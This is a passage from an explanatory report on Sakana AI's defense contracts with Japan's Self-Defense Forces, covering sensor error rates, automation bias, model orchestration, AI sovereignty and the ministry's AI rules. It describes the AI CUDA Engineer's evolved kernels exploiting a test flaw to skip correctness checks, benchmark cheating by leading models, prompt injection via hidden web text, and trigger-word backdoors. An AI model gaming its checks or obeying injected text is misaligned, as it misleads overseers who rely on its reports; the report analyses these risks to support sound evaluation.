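| Both do, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |
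| Either one does | 20 | 395 | 5% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, requiring both to agree results in one more missed launcher but removes nearly all the false alerts. For two cameras on the same drone, the result would probably be closer to 15% than to 82%.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on where the drone takes its images. Suppose troops have already reported launchers in a valley, and 200 of 1,000 images taken there show one. The single sensor would then give 190 correct alerts and 16 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be correct. The GSDF therefore can't apply a figure from one kind of mission to another.

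Such a detector still saves work, since a person checks 219 images instead of 10,000. It becomes dangerous when its alerts go straight into software that recommends where to send troops or weapons.

### Shared mistakes and planted evidence

Agreement between language models, such as those in Sakana AI's narrative search or Fugu, can mislead because the models may share the same errors. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer on which all three agree is wrong only 1.5% of the time. Now suppose one question in ten misleads all three, perhaps because each learned from the same false article. Each model can still be right 80% of the time overall, but their unanimous answers are now wrong about 14% of the time. An analyst who sees three matching answers can't tell from them which case applies.

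An opponent can deliberately cause different sensors to make the same mistake. In the launcher example, suppose 30 of the images show dummy launchers that fool the camera and the radar as easily as real ones do. The dummies add about 27 false alerts, and the share of correct alerts falls from 82% to 37%. Both sensors are working properly, but their errors are no longer independent because the opponent built the dummies to deceive both.

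Deception is easier with public information. A navy that wanted Tokyo to expect an exercise could publish a notice closing an area of sea and have several friendly news sites repeat it. The software might then count one source as several. During the Intelligence Headquarters trial, it would have no radio intercepts to check the reports against.

If the system favors storylines it hasn't listed before, an opponent could keep analysts busy by starting dozens of small, strange ones. Someone could also hide text in a web page that instructs a language model to rate the page as reliable. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text.

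### Do officers trust software too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A user may act on a false alert, or may do nothing because no alert appeared. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken part in an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). That experiment surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Japan. The cadets were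 less prone to distorted judgment than the public and better at adjusting their trust in the algorithm.

The result is encouraging, but it came from a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not from combat. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and that training may explain the difference, though the researchers say they can't prove it. GSDF officers with less training might do worse.

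Better software may make the problem harder. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 correct reports will be tempted to skip checking the next one. The pressure to decide faster, which is the reason for the March commission, adds to the temptation.

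Telling officers to be suspicious isn't enough, though. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

Checking improves the outcome only if most of the reports people reject are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 AI reports are right. If an officer corrects five of the 10 wrong ones but introduces mistakes into 5% of the right ones, which is four or five reports, the total number of correct reports barely changes.

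### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI has already published results that its own test should have rejected. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which speeds up AI programs by rewriting their kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors through Nvidia's CUDA platform. The company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

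In this evolutionary system, language models write many versions of a kernel, a test program checks whether each gives the right result and how fast it runs, and the models use the best versions to write new ones. Some versions exploited a memory flaw in the test program to avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 401* that the system "essentially marked its own homework". Kernels that avoid this check can be extremely fast because they don't have to be correct.

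A Twitter user found the flaw by examining some of the kernels. By February 24 Sakana AI had admitted it in a statement, saying that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

The company then built a stricter benchmark, which tests each kernel with varied inputs and starting conditions so that a kernel can't pass by working in one special case. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers first ran their newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual test in the field. The kernels ran 3.13 times as fast as the originals on average, but only 1.49 times as fast once the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws. A few kernels that exploited flaws in the tests had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast.

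The researchers also had language models check kernels for errors before testing them on a real processor. The three checkers, each looking for a different kind of error, were 82%, 80% and 73% accurate on sets of 30 kernels each, where random guessing would score 50%. That made them useful as a filter, but the kernels they approved still had to be tested.

Other developers have the same problem. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models could cheat on 323 (16%) of the 1,968 tasks audited from five benchmarks. In *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the benchmark's developers report that new exploits appear after they fix the old ones, and they advise people to inspect any high-scoring result.

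None of this is evidence that Sakana AI's defense software cheats. The company admitted the error within days and published work that made its own later results look worse, which is how a supplier should behave. But the method Sato proposed for intelligence also makes many attempts, scores them automatically and keeps the best. A better test can establish whether a kernel is correct, but there may be no such test for an intelligence report.

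The correction also depended on an outsider who could examine the kernels. Few people outside the ministry will see the defense systems' output, so the ministry will have to find skeptics itself and give them access.

### What would a sound trial measure?

The Intelligence Headquarters required applicants to propose how to evaluate the trial's results, so Sakana AI drafted the first version of the test for its own software. This can help because developers often know where their system is weak, but the ministry should also keep a set of test cases that Sakana AI has never seen. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used this design, withholding some tasks from the AI agents to find out whether higher scores reflected real improvement.

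The GSDF can fairly easily establish the right answers for the March commission by parking its own trucks in a wood. It can then fly the drone over them and count the mistakes, but it needs enough trucks for a precise estimate. If the software finds 19 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%, while finding 190 of 200 narrows the range to roughly 91% to 98%.

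Intelligence questions are harder to score. A test on past events is fair only if they happened after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model may remember the outcome. Asking about the future would be better. Analysts should have the test model for most of a year before the final report, which is long enough to record predictions such as "this navy will hold an exercise within 30 days" and check whether they come true.

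Percentage predictions also make it possible to measure calibration. A system is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough on its own. Suppose 30 of 100 possible exercises take place. A system that gives every one a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another system gives 30 of them an 80% chance, and 24 of those take place. It gives the other 70 a 9% chance, and six take place. The second system is about as well calibrated, but it also helps analysts distinguish likely exercises from unlikely ones.

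The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The useless system scores 0.21 and the useful one 0.10.

A sound trial would also include deliberate deception. A team independent of Sakana AI could plant forged notices, copied articles, dummy vehicles and hidden instructions among the real material. The ministry could then count how often the software accepted them and how often its users did. An average score over genuine and planted material could hide a system's poor performance on the planted items.

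Estimates of the time saved should subtract the time spent checking. If an analyst needs an hour to write a report, and the software drafts it in five minutes but the analyst needs another 50 to verify it, the software saves five minutes.

Human analysts also make mistakes. They get tired, miss posts and cling to old theories, and the ministry has said that the quality of their work varies with their skill. The fact that the software sometimes hallucinates therefore doesn't settle whether the ministry should use it.

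The American army's experience supports that reply. With the Maven Smart System, which finds targets with AI, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. This suggests a large saving of labor, but it compares different units in different decades, so it can't show how many mistakes came from the software and how many from other causes.

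A controlled comparison would show how far the output can be trusted. The ministry could assign the same questions at random to analysts working alone, analysts with an ordinary commercial AI and analysts with Sakana AI's tool. All would have the same deadline and material, including the forgeries, and the graders wouldn't know which group had written each report. The comparison needs the commercial AI group because the ministry is paying for something more reliable than commercial AI. The tool should also answer the questions without an analyst, to show whether analysts correct its mistakes or add their own.

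The graders should count how many reports contain the same mistake, as well as how many contain any mistake. Fifty analysts working alone will make different mistakes, which a colleague may notice, but if all fifty use one tool that treats a forged notice as genuine, the whole headquarters could make the same mistake at once.

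## How Japanese would the system be?

Sakana AI is a Japanese company, but it has not yet released a large language model trained from scratch. It mostly adapts and combines American and Chinese models, and its shareholders include Nvidia and Google. The government nevertheless wants Japanese AI at the core of the SDF's command and control system, and Sakana AI is a candidate to supply it. The models and hardware in the March commission are unconfirmed, so the best evidence of how Japanese the system would be comes from the company's products and the government's plans.

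### The case for Japanese AI

AI sovereignty usually means that a country can run, inspect and change the AI it depends on without another country's permission. Ha's 2025 warning about AI as a bargaining chip, which The Japan Times reported, was an argument for such sovereignty. A foreign government could exploit Japan's dependence without cutting off a service. For example, if SDF planning software ran on an American company's servers, the U.S. government could bring up the next license renewal during trade talks.

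When Sakana AI launched Fugu in June 2026, it cited export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as evidence that access can "disappear overnight". The company was promoting a product meant to reduce that risk, but the example fits Ha's warning well.

The government also hopes to maintain AI sovereignty while making commanders' decisions faster and more accurate, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System*.

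When it announced its defense subsidiary, Sakana AI also said that a domestic company knows Japan's language, geography and operating conditions. Results for Namazu Small, a model the company released in November 2026, support only part of this claim about quality. Sakana AI built the model on an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters. Namazu Small scored 86.0 on a test of long Japanese documents, against 67.0 for Nvidia's own finished version, but 8.0 on a test of factual knowledge in Japanese, slightly below Nvidia's 9.2. Sakana AI's training made the model much better at using Japanese documents but didn't increase its factual knowledge.

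### The case for American AI

*涉及中国AI，日本自卫队极为担心*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (2026), cites an August 2026 report by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that no Japanese AI outperformed its American counterparts. The *Global Times* article also describes an entirely Japanese command system as impossible at the country's present level of AI. The SDF would therefore combine American and Japanese AI to keep up with American decision-making.

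Japan also depends on the United States for fighters, missiles and much of its intelligence, so a Japanese model wouldn't make the SDF independent in a war. But if relations worsen, Japan keeps the missiles already in its depots, while a company can switch off an AI model on its own servers the same day.

### How does Fugu combine other companies' models?

Sakana AI proposes orchestration as a compromise. This is Fugu's method of dividing a task among other models. Fugu looks like a single model to its users, but it answers easy requests itself and passes parts of harder ones to models in its pool.

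Fugu builds on two research projects. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) describe the more flexible one in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. They trained a "conductor" model with 7 billion parameters, which writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, the plan gives an instruction, the model that should carry it out, and the earlier answers that model may read.

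The researchers trained the conductor by reinforcement learning on 960 problems. It earned 1 point if its plan led to the right answer, 0.5 if the answer was wrong and 0 if the software couldn't read the plan. During 200 rounds of training, it learned which models were good at what, how to word instructions for them and when to have an answer checked. Its plans averaged three steps.

| Test | Conductor | Best single model |
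|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.9 | 82.9 (GPT-5) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| Average of all seven tests | 77.3 | 74.8 (GPT-5) |

Using the best single model for each of the seven tests would have given an average of 75.8, about 1.5 points below the conductor's. The conductor's lead was larger in a more restricted comparison on three tests, where it scored 61.9 and the best single model scored 52.3. In both comparisons, the models in the pool accounted for most of the conductor's score.

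The other project, *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used a much smaller coordinator, built on an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters. The researchers trained fewer than 20,000 parameters of their own. At each turn, the coordinator picks a model and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The system scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone.

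These results help explain why orchestration appeals to a country without a leading model of its own. A small coordinator that is cheap to train can direct much stronger models. But it can't supply an ability that every model in its pool lacks, and it may not detect when a stronger model gives a subtly wrong answer.

Orchestration can also be slow. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu Ultra, the most thorough version, "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and the results were fine but not as good as Fable's. A wait that long might be acceptable for an intelligence analyst, but not for a commander under attack. The tests were informal and done at launch, and Sakana AI has since released newer versions.

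### What happens if a model disappears?

Sakana AI advertises that Fugu "keeps running if a closed model becomes unavailable". A closed model is one that customers can use only through its owner's service. If the owner withdraws it, the conductor can send the work to another model, but the answers may get worse.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues gives an idea of how much worse. They kept the three roles but sent every request to a single model, as if the others were no longer available.

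| Models available | Average of four tests | Programming test alone |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 70.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5 only | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 63.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 61.1 | 39.1 |

The loss depends on which model remains and what the user needs. The programming score hardly falls with only GPT-5 left, but drops by more than a third with only Claude Sonnet 4. All these models date from 2025, and current ones might show a different pattern. The SDF would need a warning whenever the pool changed, because an officer would see the same screen even if the answers had become less reliable.

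A conductor handles missing models better if it has been trained with some of them unavailable. Nielsen and colleagues trained theirs further, letting it use only a random part of the pool for each question. Afterward, it could work with open models alone, which anyone can download and run, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the same restrictions. That is encouraging for sovereignty, since no foreign company can switch off a downloaded copy.

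However, the SDF couldn't repeat this with the same pool, because two of the three open models were from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the government reportedly wants to exclude Chinese models. That would leave only Google's Gemma 3, the weakest model in the pool. It averaged 32.1 on the seven tests, compared with 77.3 for the full conductor. Newer open models from American companies would do better, but there is no confirmed score for a Fugu that used only those.

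Fugu protects customers well against a dispute with one company but much less against a dispute with the American government. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* lists Claude, Gemini and GPT agents in Fugu's pool at launch, all from American companies. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of withdrawing its model in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 8,000. A 5% chance that Washington restricts all three at once would raise that to about 1 in 20.

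Both research coordinators had started from Alibaba models. In the summer of 2026, Sakana AI trained a Fugu conductor from Google's open Gemma 4 instead and reported that it coordinated other models as well as before. The company wants to offer different conductors to customers with different sovereignty requirements.

This is good evidence that Sakana AI can remove Chinese technology from the conductor without losing performance. It doesn't show how Fugu would perform without American models, because the company replaced the conductor's Chinese starting point with an American one and didn't change the pool.

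### From the conductor to the shareholders

A system can combine Japanese and foreign layers. The table covers the technology Sakana AI has publicly described; the SDF's version may differ.

| Layer | Foreign part | Could another country cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Conductor | Starts from an Alibaba or Google model | Not once the SDF holds a copy |
| Pool models | Claude, Gemini and GPT at launch | Yes, if closed; not if downloaded |
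| Chips | Nvidia | New deliveries, but not chips already installed |
| Cloud | Google's platform, for some customers | Yes, unless the SDF uses its own computers |
| Staff | Researchers from many countries | Not if the defense team is Japanese |
| Data | Foreign models may receive part of a task | No, but secrets could leak |
| Ownership | Nvidia, Google, Citi and Salesforce Ventures | No, but shareholders may have influence |

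The conductor and the pool could become more Japanese, because Sakana AI has begun work on Sawara, its first foundation model trained from scratch. Ha called this kind of training "the only thing [left] for us to become a full-stack company", according to Faisal. The small version is due about a year before the March commission ends, so the company could still use it for that work. Until then, even Namazu, its line of Japanese-language models, depends on foreign ones. Faisal says these come from Meta and DeepSeek, and the newer Namazu Small starts from Nvidia's Nemotron.

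Chips will probably be the hardest layer to replace. Sakana AI plans to add Nemotron to Fugu and to use Nvidia's computing technology with it. Nvidia is an American company that relies heavily on factories in Taiwan, so a war there could stop deliveries just when Japan needed more chips. The SDF could keep spare processors, but they would gradually become outdated.

The cloud is easier to avoid. Under its partnership with Google, Sakana AI will offer products on Google's platform to government organizations and other customers that need strict control of their data. But it also plans a version of Namazu Small that customers can run on their own computers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 15 gigabytes, so one well-equipped machine could hold it. Running the model this way is clearly better for secret work, although the military would have to maintain the machines.

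How much data foreign models receive depends heavily on the orchestration method. Suppose an officer asks for the safest route to a hidden ammunition depot. Trinity's coordinator gives each model it selects the original question and the full record of the discussion, so any American model it picked would receive the depot's location. The conductor could use its third list to show a foreign model only the part about road conditions. But the researchers rewarded their conductor for right answers, not for keeping secrets, so it might include the location if that improved the answer. Fixed rules about what may leave the building would be safer than letting a language model decide. Fugu's standard version lets customers remove particular models from the pool, which is one such rule.

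Sakana AI describes its researchers, who came to Japan from around the world, as one of its greatest strengths, but some of them may be unable to work on secret defense projects. According to a Sakana AI job listing for a public-sector specialist, the company may hire only Japanese citizens for the post, or give them preference, because the work could involve state or defense secrets. The listing also mentions background checks. The defense team could still use methods that foreign colleagues have published, but it might not be able to show those colleagues why a method failed on secret data.

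Rogers, one of the company's two American senior advisers, headed the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Moran, the other, was a CIA station chief. They could help the company understand what American forces expect from an ally's software. Neither is confirmed to have a role in the two Japanese contracts. An adviser doesn't normally control a company's decisions or have access to its customers' secrets, but the ministry should still want to know what information these two can see.

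The sizes of the foreign shareholders' stakes are unconfirmed. Japanese companies have invested too, and a small shareholder can't usually tell a company what to build. Dependence on suppliers that are also shareholders may matter more. Nvidia supplies chips and models, Google supplies models and a cloud platform, and both have invested in Sakana AI. Replacing either company's technology would therefore mean dropping a product supplied by an investor.

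### The plan of August 2026

On August 10, 2026, Jiji Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government was considering Japanese AI for the core of the SDF's command and control system, with links to advanced American AI. It would be the first AI in that system. Jiji expected the policy to appear in the three national security documents that the government planned to revise by the end of the year.

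According to the *Global Times*, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that only Japanese citizens would develop the system and that Sakana AI would exclude Chinese models when supplying the SDF, although it had used them in developing Fugu. *曝日本研究为自卫队配AI参谋*, published by the Chinese portal China.com (2026), described the design as Japanese AI managing American AI. These Chinese outlets have an interest in stressing Japan's dependence on foreign technology, but the *Global Times* attributes its main points to named Japanese newspapers, and Jiji Press independently reported that the system would combine Japanese and American AI.

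This design closely resembles Fugu, which may be why Sakana AI is a strong contender. "Core" could mean several things. A Japanese conductor might only pass questions to American models and collect the answers, or Japanese models might handle all the secret data and make the final recommendation, using American models only for extra help. The second design would give Japan much more control. The SDF could check which it had by disconnecting the American models during an exercise and seeing which tasks its staff could still complete.

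A ban on Chinese models also has to define which models count as Chinese. If it covers anything derived from a Chinese model, it rules out TinySwallow, which came from two Alibaba models. Sakana AI could use TAID on a pair of American models instead, though it would have to repeat the training and testing. Whether the ban would apply to the March commission is unconfirmed.

The reasons for excluding Chinese models differ from the concerns about American ones. China couldn't switch off a model that Japan had downloaded, but the model's developers could have trained it to behave differently when its input contains certain words, and such behavior is hard to find by testing. American developers could do the same, but Japan has more reason to trust an ally.

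### Palantir and the other candidates

The government was also looking at American products. Four days before the Jiji Press report, *Алгоритм к бою* (Sinyavskaya, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that Tokyo might adopt technology from Palantir and Anduril, and that one of the systems had already been used in Ukraine and Iran. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software. The article also mentions a Japanese platform under development with Mitsubishi, which matches the joint staff's project with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

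The ministry could buy from both Palantir and Sakana AI, since they aren't direct substitutes. Palantir sells a platform that brings an organization's data together and connects it to maps, users and AI models, while Sakana AI's strength is the models and the software that coordinates them. Running the Japanese coordination software inside the American platform would probably be the fastest way to get a working system, and it would fit the ministry's plan to start with foreign technology.

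It could also leave Japan with less control than the word "core" suggests. Once thousands of officers have learned a platform and years of data are in its format, replacing it becomes expensive even if every model inside it is Japanese. The ministry could limit this by requiring in the first contract that all its data be exportable in a format other companies' software can read.

Sakana AI also has Japanese competition. Mitsubishi Heavy and the electronics company NEC are expanding their defense partnership to drones and AI, and will work together on operational planning and command and control, according to Japan Today's *Mitsubishi Heavy, NEC expand ties into defense drone, AI tech development*. Both companies have much more experience with military equipment than Sakana AI. A larger contractor might build the system and buy only the conductor from Sakana AI.

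### Sakana Defense

Sakana AI founded Sakana Defense on November 27, 2026, to make defense and intelligence one of its main businesses. Ito, the former diplomat, is chairman and chief executive, and Sato is chief operating officer. The subsidiary aims to win orders for AI in command systems and drones, according to *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*. Sakana AI didn't disclose how many people work at the subsidiary.

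Having a separate company, Sakana Defense, makes it easier to limit secret projects to cleared staff and keep project data away from Sakana AI's international research teams. How much this reduces foreign influence depends on unconfirmed details, such as whether Sakana Defense has its own computers and whether the parent company's investors can see its contracts.

In August, Jiji Press reported that the government was considering Japanese AI for the command system. By November 30, it was reporting that the Defense Ministry planned to adopt Japanese AI, with Sakana AI's model "among candidates". The ministry hadn't announced a supplier, and neither the March commission nor the new subsidiary guarantees that Sakana AI will be chosen.

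It is unconfirmed whether the final text of the revised security documents includes the policy. Even if it does, a commitment to "domestic AI" would leave the ministry to decide how much of the system has to be Japanese. Sakana AI already qualifies if the rule covers only the company that signs the contract, but if it also covers the model's original training, Sakana AI will have nothing to offer until Sawara is ready.

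## What limits apply to its use, and who objects?

Japanese law restricts the SDF's use of force much more tightly than its analysis of data, so most of the limits on Sakana AI's two systems come from ministry policies, which the ministry can rewrite, and from the company's promises.

### Article 9 and exclusive defense

Article 9 of the constitution renounces war and bars Japan from maintaining armed forces. Governments have long held that it allows the minimum force necessary for self-defense, and that the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) stay within that limit. The resulting policy is called *senshu bōei*, or exclusive defense. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the SDF is constitutional, so governments and parliament have largely set the limit.

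Japan may use force only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have attacked Japan, or an attack on a country with close ties to Japan must threaten Japan's own survival. There must be no other suitable way to respond, and the force must be the minimum necessary. The prime minister orders the Self-Defense Forces into action, normally with parliament's prior approval.

These limits do not bar software from counting trucks, but the judgment of whether a strike is legal can depend on the software's report. The government holds that an attack begins when the enemy starts to carry it out, which can be before the first missile lands. Suppose an AI report states that crews are fueling launchers to fire on Japan. A Japanese strike could be self-defense if the report is right, but it would be a preemptive attack if the crews are only training. The software should therefore list what the sensors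 detected, such as fuel trucks beside launchers, separately from any guess about what the crews intend.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 guideline

The ministry issued its first general policy on AI, *防衛省AI活用推進基本方針*, in July 2024. The policy named seven uses, including analyzing "vast" amounts of information from the internet and social media. Another was command and control, where the ministry hoped to improve targeting and offer commanders options. Both of Sakana AI's projects fit uses the ministry had chosen before it hired the company.

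The ministry wrote that AI only supports human judgment and that people must stay involved. It also said a task is suitable for AI when people have identified the problem, a right answer exists, AI can help find it, and there is enough good data. Counting trucks can meet all four conditions, but working out what a foreign government intends is a poor fit because analysts may never learn the right answer.

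In June 2025, the Ministry of Defense issued the more specific research rules promised in the 2024 policy, in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). The rules apply to projects that develop AI equipment, such as ATLA's. Each project is first classified by risk. The equipment is low-risk if the AI's output does not affect a function with "destructive capability" in the system it belongs to. Any other project needs a legal and policy review and is classified as high-risk if it passes.

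| | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal and policy review** | None | Before the project starts; a project that fails is canceled |
| **Technical review** | None; the project office checks its own work, for example at progress meetings | AI specialists review the project before it starts and before design approval, testing and operation |

In the legal review, officials and legal experts check the planned equipment against the main rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The equipment must allow its users to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. It also must not be a lethal weapon that operates without any human involvement.

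The technical review covers seven requirements: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and legal compliance. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the design discourages overreliance on the AI and whether someone in the development organization, including its companies, is accountable. The office running a low-risk project works through the same questions itself, without an outside check.

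The risk classification of the March commission is unconfirmed. A small model that writes reports aboard a scouting drone would probably be low-risk, but the same model on an attack drone would be high-risk if its labels helped choose the target. The distinction could soon matter. China's state broadcaster CCTV reported in September 2026 that a draft Japanese plan included about 52,000 unmanned systems over five years, among them some 10,000 long-range drones for attacking land targets and 7,500 for reconnaissance and surveillance.

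The resource allocation software is harder to classify. Its output clearly affects a destructive function if it sends coordinates straight to a missile launcher. The project office could argue otherwise if an officer reads the coordinates and types them into a separate system, even though wrong coordinates would make the missile hit the same building in both cases. Classifying software by its foreseeable use would address this problem better than classifying it by how the machines are connected.

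The guideline probably does not cover the Intelligence Headquarters contract, which pays for a survey and a trial, not equipment development. The system would still have to follow the ministry's general AI policy.

### What does the Defense AI Vision add?

The ministry revised that general policy on November 27, 2026, when it published the Defense AI Vision. The old policy required human involvement, while the new one states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The five principles appear in 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026):

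| Principle | What it would mean for an analysis system |
|---|---|
| People judge and take responsibility | They set its purpose and authority, supervise it and can intervene |
| Responsible use under law and rules | Research and use follow international and domestic law |
| Safety, reliability, transparency and accountability | Staff keep testing it in use, can return to an earlier version and can trace the data behind a judgment |
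| Continuous, autonomous access to technology and data | The ministry can update, stop or replace it without depending on one supplier |
| Fast adoption and improvement, starting from the mission | The ministry adopts it to solve a military problem, then keeps improving it |

The ministry also writes that it does not want "command and control in which AI makes the judgments". In intelligence work, AI is to sort and compare large amounts of material and flag what people should look at, while people are to judge an opponent's intentions. Sakana AI's narrative system went a little further by producing a hypothesis about China's strategy. That fits the new policy as long as analysts treat such hypotheses as leads.

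Choosing what people look at is a powerful role. If software passes 20 of 10,000 images to an analyst, no person judges the other 9,980. Analysts could check a random sample of the rejected images to find out what the software misses.

The ministry also wants people to do more than confirm AI output. They would set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the risk, and step in when necessary. This is better than clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day, but it could weaken human control. Requiring approval is safer for a strike, because if an officer only has the power to step in, the AI's choice goes ahead whenever the officer is busy.

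日本時事新聞 notes that the ministry has left it to later plans to specify which missions need human supervision and at what stage. The most important limit on Sakana AI's system is therefore still unwritten. The ministry repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. This is national policy, not a treaty obligation, because countries have not agreed to negotiate binding rules on such weapons.

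### Testing Sakana AI's promises

Sakana AI's defense policy says that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, are outside the scope of its group, including its subsidiaries. The policy opens with the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Defense Department, in which Anthropic wanted to keep both uses out of its contracts. Sakana AI also says it uses technical design and contract terms to prevent its products from serving "as a means for the autonomous use of lethal force". Otherwise it trusts Japan's existing legal framework.

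These promises are narrow. The company mentions design and contract terms only for lethal force, and names no mechanism to prevent surveillance. A promise against "mass" surveillance could still allow a file on 300 activists. Software that picks a target and waits for an officer to press a button is not fully autonomous, even if the officer always presses it.

| Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
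|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Hardly, without seeing the data and search records |
| No fully autonomous weapons | Partly, since outsiders may see a weapon but not its software settings |
| Contract terms against autonomous lethal use | Yes, if the company or the ministry publishes them |
| Technical safeguards | Only with access to the software |
| Compliance with Japanese law | Usually only after someone learns of a violation and takes it to court or parliament |

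Publishing the contract terms would be the easiest way to make the policy more credible, because a clause that forbids autonomous attacks need not reveal how the software works or where the GSDF uses it.

Sakana AI's case for relying on the law has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, which is a good reason for parliament to decide what the SDF may do. The company's evidence that the law works is weaker. It cites the SDF's missions to protect the weapons and equipment of American and other allied forces, which the SDF has carried out every year since 2017 without its weapons harming anyone. But an escort that nobody attacks has little reason to fire, so this record does not show how well the law would restrain the SDF in a war.

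Sakana AI also cites the 2015 security legislation as codifying exclusive defense. But the same legislation loosened the limits on Japan's military by allowing it, for the first time, to use force over an attack on another country. Earlier governments had held that the constitution did not permit this.

If the law changes again, the company's two exclusions will remain, but almost everything else in its policy will change with the law. Some of the rules are easy to change. The cabinet sets the principles on arms exports, which the company lists as another safeguard, and can revise them without a vote in parliament. The cabinet also adopts the three national security documents that the government is now revising. If a future government decided that the SDF could strike earlier or farther away, Sakana AI could supply the software without changing its policy.

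The company could also rewrite the policy itself. A clause in a signed contract would last longer, because both sides normally have to agree to change it.

### When does human approval become a formality?

Suppose Japan is under attack and the prime minister has ordered the SDF to respond. A drone's model reports a missile launcher at the edge of a wood. A staff officer recommends a strike, and a commander approves it. People could exercise judgment at four points:

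| Stage | What people should decide | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Where to search and how certain the software must be | They keep the default settings |
| Recommendation | Whether the picture shows a launcher and whether civilians are nearby | The officer reads only the sentence and a percentage |
| Approval | Whether the strike is legal and worth the likely harm | The commander assumes the officer has checked |
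| After approval | Whether new information should stop the strike | Nobody is still watching the vehicle |

The number of people who review a strike matters less than the evidence each one sees. Suppose 10 of 100 launcher reports are wrong. If the officer examines the pictures and catches half the errors, and the commander independently catches half of the rest, two or three mistaken strikes go ahead. If the commander reads only the recommendation, five go ahead. If the officer also reads only the software's sentence, all 10 can go ahead, even though two people approved each one.

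The other problem is that officers may not have time to check every report. If 30 reports arrive in an hour and a careful check takes five minutes, one officer can check 12, and the other 18 must wait or go forward unchecked. More officers would help, but the SDF is short of them. Jiji Press reported that the ministry is also pushing for speed because it does not want to fall behind the pace of American decisions.

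Every version of this case has a person in the chain of command, and none would count as a fully autonomous weapon under Sakana AI's definition. The 2025 guideline requires "an appropriate level of human judgment" only if the project goes to legal review, and it sets no minimum time or evidence for an individual decision.

The ministry could write more practical rules, such as requiring that the software not send a strike recommendation until the officer has opened the image, and that it record what each person viewed and for how long. If an officer has approved 500 reports in a row, either the software is almost perfect or the officer has stopped checking. The officer also needs to be able to reject a recommendation, which is why Iwata's question about who can challenge the AI's advice matters.

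If a strike hits a vehicle that turns out to be a school bus, people bear the responsibility under the Defense AI Vision. But the commander may blame the officer, the officer may blame the software, and the company may blame the settings the GSDF chose. A record of who saw what would help a court or inquiry divide the responsibility. It would also give each person a reason to look at the picture before a strike.

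### Could the analysis reach Japanese residents?
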